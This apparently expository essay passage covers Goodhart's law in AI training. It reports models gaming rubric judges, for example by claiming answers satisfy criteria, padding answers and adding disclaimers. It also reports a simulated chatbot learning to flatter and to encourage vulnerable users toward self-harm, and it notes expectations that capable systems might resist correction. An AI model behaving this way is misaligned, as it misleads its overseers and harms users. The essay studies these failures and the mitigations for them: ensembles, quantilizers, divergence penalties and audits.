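Mahmoud and colleagues studied what happens when a model trains on such rewards in medicine and science. To separate the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric, they had a panel of three stronger models apply the same rubrics to the same answers. They then calculated the share of newly credited criteria, weighted by points, that all three panel members rejected. With a weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and didn't trend upward.

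Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, credited claims that the answer only implied, or accepted a mention of the right topic in place of the specific point. When the weak judge was used for training, the medical model's HealthBench score also rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiment. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

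A good judge can't correct a fault in the rubric itself. The three panel models compared the original model's answers with those it gave after medical training with the stronger judge. They preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Without the rubric, their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows.

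| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6 per cent depended on whether it was correct or left something out. A rubric's author can easily list the facts a good answer should mention, but can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble. During training the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) adds that 8.4 per cent of the points rewarded things like advising the user to see a doctor, and that a model can earn these points by adding the same disclaimer to every answer.

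Every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data had a positive weight, so their study doesn't show that negative points would fail. HealthBench is less one-sided, with about 76 per cent of its weight on things to include and 22 per cent on correctness and things to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues' study is also correlational, and its final judges were language models. Adding penalties is an obvious next experiment, though earlier examples suggest a model could avoid many of them by saying less.

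In other experiments, models exploited the judge more directly. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model increasingly stated that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when they lacked the explanation the rubric asked for. By step 600, all eight of its answers to a given prompt got full marks on 41.2 per cent of prompts, so the rubric could no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones on those prompts. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases, which let them see when a model began to exploit those biases.

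The most advanced models also game their evaluations. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, published in The Korea Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu blames this on training that relentlessly optimizes narrow measures.

### Is recognising a value enough?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued in a 2023 LessWrong post that language models had weakened the old worry, shared by Yudkowsky, that people would specify human values incompletely. He pointed out that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people, and that anyone could consult its judgement. If he is right, people may not need to write a formula for kindness, because they can ask a model whether an act was kind.

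Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected a capable AI system to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. Barnett answered that people now have something close to a usable function for scoring outcomes, and that obtaining one had once seemed a large part of the problem. He said he hadn't accused them of predicting that AI would fail to understand human values.

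The simulation by Williams and colleagues supports the critics' distinction. After training, the same model gave most users sound advice but encouraged the vulnerable ones to harm themselves. It could evidently still produce good advice, but it had learned to give bad advice when that would earn more approval.

Barnett could reply that the approval ratings were at fault, and that a good judge would have penalised the harmful advice. The rubric experiments partly support him, because the panel models' overall judgement was apparently a better guide than the rubric's formula. Training had made the answers worse, and the models rated them as worse when judging them as a whole, but rated them as better when using the rubric.

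But nobody had trained a model to score well on that overall judgement. If someone did, training would favour answers that the panel overrates, and the panel's record on ordinary answers wouldn't show how many such answers exist. Williams and colleagues' filter, also a language model asked to recognise harm, led to subtler manipulation in some settings. A judge that agrees with people about typical cases is real progress on specifying values, but that agreement isn't evidence that its scores will stay accurate when a model is trained to raise them.

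Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, says in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules. It gives the example of a rule to always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, Anthropic thinks it might generalise to caring more about protecting itself than about the person's needs. A rubric that rewards disclaimers could have the same effect.

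Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to argue around, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make weapons that could kill many people. The constitution describes what the company wants, which isn't evidence that training achieves it. Anthropic also says it uses Claude to rank possible answers against the constitution and trains on the results. The written description of good judgement therefore still has to pass through a scoring process.

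### What if there is no single set of values to learn?

Most of these arguments assume that people have a definite set of values that a score can accurately or inaccurately reflect. Charlie Steiner rejects this assumption in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last essay in a series on AI systems that learn human values. He argues that people are physical systems, and that we must choose how to model someone before we can work out what they want. Several models may fit a person's behaviour equally well and still disagree about what the person wants.

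Ben's friend, for example, wants the loan at midnight but may be glad the next morning that Ben refused. A reward model trained on ratings he gives right away would learn that lending is kind, while one trained on ratings he gives a month later might learn the opposite. Collecting more ratings of either kind wouldn't settle which kind to use.

Steiner calls the usual picture of Goodhart's law "Absolute Goodhart", in which human values are a tiny target that a machine must hit exactly, so learning them looks hopeless. He proposes "Relative Goodhart" instead, in which people can only compare one set of inferred values with another. On easy questions, the sets agree and the two pictures look the same. For example, almost any way of modelling a friend would imply that he doesn't want to lose his home.

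On this view, a machine can go wrong by modelling people in ways they would object to, or by settling conflicts between models in ways they dislike. It can also push the world into situations so strange that the idea of what people prefer no longer makes sense. Steiner therefore thinks a machine should learn both what people want and how they want it to interpret them. On a calm day, the friend might say that his morning judgement should count for more than his midnight one.

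Steiner's argument doesn't fully establish that people lack true values. Values can be hard to infer and still exist, and a sceptic could say that the friend's calm judgement is his real preference. A bad proxy would also be unsafe even if people had no true values, since a chatbot that flatters someone into financial ruin has failed under any reasonable model of what he wants.

Steiner wants machines to avoid situations unlike those in which people formed their preferences. A reader of the essay objected that sometimes every available option will be unfamiliar, because the future always differs from the past, especially if people want AI to invent new technologies. Steiner leaves open how a machine should learn how people want to be interpreted, and how it should use what it learns to make plans.

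## What limits the damage when a proxy has to be used?

Employers, platforms and AI developers have to judge people and systems before anyone settles what human values are, so they will keep using proxies. They can limit the damage by changing the scoring formula, trusting it less, selecting less aggressively for high scores, or replacing it in time.

### Changing the formula

If the weights are 1.01 and 1, maximizing a weighted sum puts all of Ben's ten hours into one kind of help, while maximizing a score that uses logarithms splits them almost evenly. A score can also require a minimum of each indicator, or count only the worst one.

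These formulas also tolerate much larger mistakes. Suppose the score gives 2 points for an hour of favours (x) and 1 for an hour of company (y). The table shows what Ben does under each formula. If the neighbour needs both kinds of help, the good he does is x × y. If the weights are right, it is 2x + y.

| Formula | Favours | Company | Good done if x × y | Good done if 2x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
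| Weighted sum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Weighted sum, at least 3 hours of each | 7 | 3 | 21 | 17 |
| Weighted sum of logarithms | 6.7 | 3.3 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| Lower of the two | 5 | 5 | 25 | 15 |

The last three formulas protect the neighbour who needs both, but they do 15 to 25 per cent worse when the plain sum was right.

Safeguards against neglecting any one indicator have their own weaknesses. Formulas that penalise low levels heavily can imply strange valuations. The Human Development Index's formula, for example, implied that a year of life in Zimbabwe was worth 51 cents. A required minimum becomes a target itself, and English ambulance services "corrected" their recorded response times to just under eight minutes to meet theirs. Counting only the worst indicator makes the score sensitive to noise. If someone is equally good on five indicators and each reading has an independent, normally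 distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest reading will be 1.16 too low on average.

None of these formulas protects a feature that was left out. If the neighbour also needs someone to notice that her illness is getting worse, the time Ben spends on that adds nothing to his score under any of the four.

### Treating the score as evidence

A designer who writes a reward for a robot usually has certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), the robot treats the reward as evidence of what she wanted in those situations, instead of an instruction that holds everywhere. It considers many possible true rewards and asks how likely the designer would have been to write this proxy if each were the true one. The method assumes that this chance is proportional to:

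e^(β × the average true reward that the proxy produces in the design situations)

where β stands for how good she is at choosing proxies. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The researchers tested this in a simulated world called Lavaland. The designer, Alice, wants the robot to reach a target quickly, keep off the grass and avoid lava, but she chooses the robot's reward in a world without lava. The robot still avoids lava when it later encounters some, even if Alice has given it no separate indicator for lava and it has to reason from raw observations.

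Inference alone wouldn't keep the robot off the lava. Suppose a route across it takes four steps, a route around it takes eight, and each step loses 1 point. Alice's reward is equally consistent with crossing lava being worth −10, 0 or +10. The short route scores better on average (−4 points against −8) but worse in the worst case (−14 against −8), so only a robot that plans for the worst case goes around. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other ways to plan cautiously, such as comparing each situation's reward with that of a familiar baseline.

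A robot that plans like this may also avoid a bridge if Alice's world had none. The method assumes the proxy worked in the situations she considered. If she had close friends in mind and still wrongly penalised frank words between them, the robot would treat the penalty as good evidence of what she wanted.

### Asking several reward models

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compare several reward models to find unreliable scores. They trained five on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The five models should mostly give similar scores to answers like those in the data, but their scores may differ for unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared the average of the five scores with two cautious alternatives: the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

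Suppose the five models score two answers to the user whose friend gambles:

| Answer | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank warning | 6, 6, 7, 6, 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Flattery | 4, 5, 14, 5, 5 | 6.6 | 4 | −0.3 |

The third model's mistake is enough to make flattery win on the average, but not on either cautious score.

As in OpenAI's 2022 experiment, a larger "gold" model stood in for people. In some runs, Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of its verdicts to roughly match how often human raters disagree. When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious score led to overoptimization, but the plain average did if some verdicts were reversed. Using five models improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent without reversed verdicts and by up to about 75 per cent with them.

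With reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced overoptimization but also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) objects that running several reward models takes extra memory and computing power. Coste and colleagues consider the extra demand modest, since training five copies of an existing model takes far fewer resources than building a bigger one. A more serious limit is that five models trained on the same comparisons share any flaws in those comparisons. If people reliably preferred flattery, all five would score it highly and there would be no disagreement to penalise. Neth similarly points out that several proxies used at once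 can all miss a feature that nobody can measure.

### Choosing at random from good options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed limiting the search for high-scoring actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her idea with a program told to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Her alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts with actions from a trusted source, such as those careful people take. It ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

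If q is 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, so no action becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under the trusted source. This limits harm that the score doesn't capture. Let k be the average hidden harm of the trusted actions. Then:

expected harm = sum of (new chance × harm) ≤ sum of (trusted chance / q × harm) = k/q

Suppose the scores of the trusted actions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the average hidden harm is 0.02 in the same units.

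| Picks from | Average score | Most expected harm | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.63 |

Going from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent adds 0.7 to the score and multiplies the possible harm by ten. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n sampling, because picking the best of n answers makes any particular answer at most n times as likely. A developer who chooses among 16 answers therefore multiplies the expected hidden harm by at most 16.

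*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) explains that the guarantee requires a limit on how much hidden good an action can do. If half of the trusted actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm, the average hidden effect is zero. But if the harmful actions score slightly higher, a quantilizer that picks from the top half will choose only harmful ones. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying the trusted source has a guarantee.

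Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, although the real aim was to stay upright and move forward. On all three tasks, a system that maximised the proxy exploited it, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer that used the top 1 per cent clearly outperformed copying the demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too generous. One of the other two tasks, a pinball game, was the only one for which the theory gave a guarantee. The quantilizers learned from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations, so they only approximated the ideal version in the theory.

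Repeated choices weaken the protection. If a system picks from the top half at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 1,024 times as likely as it would be without that selection. Ranking whole plans instead avoids this, but the system then needs a trusted source of whole plans.

### Penalties for drifting from a trusted system

AI developers more often let the system maximise its score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

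score − β × KL divergence

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. Kwa and colleagues proved that the penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³, so one answer in a billion scores above 1,000. A model that gives such answers once in a hundred times raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If it instead gives answers that score above a million once in 100,000 times, it gains at least as much at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The KL penalty therefore gets smaller as the cheating gets more extreme. With the second change, the model behaves as it did before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so its true quality hardly changes. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the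 first change would require a KL divergence of about 5,000.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence, and quality may rise as well. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from a publicly available reward model. If a model gave the best text they found in one of every hundred answers, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13, so the search found no way to raise the average score much while keeping the divergence small. If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty can raise quality without limit.

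A developer can prevent the failure by capping the score of each answer. With a cap of 100, an answer given once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.001 to the average. Capping only the average score doesn't work, because rare, enormous scores can still bring it close to the cap. The model then gains most by moving back towards its original behaviour, which removes any improvement.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends two changes to the penalty. The first is to compare the situations a system ends up in, not only what it does in each. A program that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin each time barely changes its individual actions, but the patient's glucose can end up far outside the healthy range. The second is to replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence. If an outcome becomes 1,000 times as likely, its contribution to the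 KL divergence scales with the logarithm of that ratio, about 7, while its contribution to χ² scales with the ratio itself. Under χ², the two heavy-tailed tricks above would receive penalties of about 100,000 and 100 million, so the more extreme one would no longer get the smaller penalty. Kwa and colleagues note that making only the first change does not fix the weakness of the KL divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove how much true reward this penalty protects. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted system, and put both on a common scale. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an unrelated error. The average error can't rise by more than √χ², so:

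gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

If r is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation at a χ² of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or half a standard deviation. If the same gain takes a χ² of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The formula holds only if the new system does nothing that the trusted one never does.

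They compared the penalties in five simulations where they knew the true reward. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed, and a system trained on it without a penalty kept the motorway fast by blocking the on-ramps. The table gives the true reward (higher is better) for each penalty at the strength that worked best.

| Task | Trusted system | No penalty | Usual KL penalty | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
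|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

The χ² penalty did much better in the insulin and tomato tasks. For the chatbot, where penalising actions and penalising situations are equivalent, its lead was small compared with the variation between runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24. The researchers chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer can't see in practice. The theory gives a recommended strength, but calculating it requires knowing the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

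### Does an agent have to maximise its evaluation?

All these methods restrain a system that is trying to get a high score. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, argued in 2022 that people need not build such a system. He presumably cares about his brother in some imperfect way, but he finds it hard to believe that a much smarter version of himself would end up doing things his brother would deeply regret. That would happen if every imperfection became disastrous as intelligence grew. He also wouldn't choose a plan for his brother's life by rating a trillion plans and carrying out the one with the highest rating, because he knows that this would favour plans he had misjudged.

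Turner distinguishes between wanting his brother to do well and wanting a plan that Turner himself would rate highly. An agent with the first kind of goal uses its evaluations to help it choose a plan, and has no reason to look for plans that it would mistakenly rate highly.

Turner imagines Yudkowsky replying that evolution built care for relatives into people over many generations, that nobody knows how it works, and that people don't search hard enough to run into the worst errors. Turner answers that explaining where a mechanism came from doesn't explain why it keeps working. But he relies mainly on his own prediction of how a smarter version of himself would behave, which is weak evidence. He has since called his presentation somewhat confused, though he still publishes the argument.

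His argument also leaves open how to train such an agent. The chatbots learned to flatter users without comparing a trillion plans, because training favoured whatever earned approval. A developer who wants an agent that cares about users, and trains it by rewarding high scores, may still get one that has learned to please the scorer.

### Changing the proxy before it fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider letting people replace the proxy at regular intervals. Suppose a recommendation system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement quality. A proxy made of revenue and engagement quality helps at first, because improving those two does more good. If the system goes too far and diversity and well-being become scarce, the designer should switch to a proxy made of diversity and well-being.

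"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves that optimizing a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most will raise the true value at first, if the machine doesn't waste resources. Replacing the proxy soon enough can therefore keep the improvement going. A machine that might waste resources could do serious harm for little benefit. For example, a content recommender could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in ad revenue. The only safe choice would then be to switch the machine off immediately.

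"Consequences of Misaligned AI" shows that if the machine can hold everything outside the proxy constant, any gain in a correctly weighted proxy is a real gain. If the designer also repeatedly chooses the most and least important attributes and lets the machine trade only between them, the process reaches the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires measuring each attribute and how much it matters, but people use proxies because they can't measure these things. Holding unmeasured attributes constant is just as hard. He discusses a less demanding method called chill optimization. People use the best proxy they can find, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop if they get worse. They only need to judge the direction of change, as Ben's friends do when they can tell that he has become less kind but can't say by how much.

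It can be hard to tell even whether things are getting better or worse. If Ben lends his friend money every week, the friend may seem happier for months before Ben's savings run out. Things can also get worse for reasons unrelated to the proxy. And people may keep using a proxy when they should stop. Facebook's users were already telling its researchers in 2018 that their feeds had got worse, but the company kept a positive weight on angry reactions until 2020. Neth adds that with an AI system, the method only works if the system lets people switch it off.

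Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) that waiting for a decline is too risky for general-purpose AI. Whether optimization helps or harms depends on the tails of the error, which nobody can measure without a full description of what people want, so nobody can tell in advance when optimization will start to do harm. They expect a sufficiently capable system to resist correction once it has gone wrong, so they want developers to set a limit beforehand, either by ending training early with a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

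Maier and colleagues' argument supports caution better than it supports any particular limit. If nobody knows where the breaking point is, nobody can tell whether a given limit stops short of it, and a very strict limit could give up large benefits. They call the worst outcome a plausible default, but the theorems behind this claim cover specific families of distributions, some of which have good outcomes. Their case for a fixed limit is strongest where a mistake would be irreversible, because stopping after the decline begins would be too late.

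### What institutions can do

A school or regulator can use a measure to inform people's judgement without attaching pay to it. This removes much of the reason to game the measure, but may also remove its effect. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman's *The Impact of Diagnostic Feedback to Teachers on Student Learning* (2010) reports a randomised trial in government primary schools in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. The trial gave teachers detailed results from low-stakes tests and sent observers to their classrooms. Teachers worked harder while being observed, but their pupils did no better on independent tests than pupils in other schools.

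The same researchers also tested paying teachers bonuses for better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), they found that after two years, pupils in the bonus schools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.17 higher in language than pupils in schools without bonuses. Pupils in the bonus schools also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonuses, so the teachers hadn't simply moved effort away from other subjects.

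A trial in Kenya had the opposite result. Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer report in *Teacher Incentives* (2010) that prizes for teachers raised scores on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but not on other exams. Teachers held more test preparation sessions, but came to school no more often and set no more homework. The two trials used different tests, prizes and schools, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Researchers in both trials could detect gaming because they also measured things that earned no reward.

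Another option is to keep secret what the measure will cover. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), the economist Edward Lazear worked out when this helps. Suppose a test covers 10 of 100 topics, and a pupil gains 10 points for each tested topic she knows. If the teacher announces the topics, she learns those 10. If he doesn't, each topic is worth 1 point on average. She then learns all 100 if the effort of learning each one is as bad to her as losing half a point, but none if it is as bad as losing 2 points. Secrecy therefore spreads effort across more topics when learning is easy or the reward is large, but can otherwise lead pupils to make no effort at all.

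Better evidence supports checking the people who do the measuring. In Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), on a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The reform combined several changes, so the trial doesn't show how much the repeated measurements achieved on their own.

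Audits can also push misconduct elsewhere. *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), by Benjamin Olken, compared what officials in more than 600 Indonesian villages said they had spent on roads with engineers' estimates of what the roads should have cost. Telling villages that they were certain to face a government audit, rather than the usual 4 per cent chance of one, cut the missing share of spending by eight percentage points. But in the audited villages, relatives of the officials in charge became more likely to get jobs on the project.
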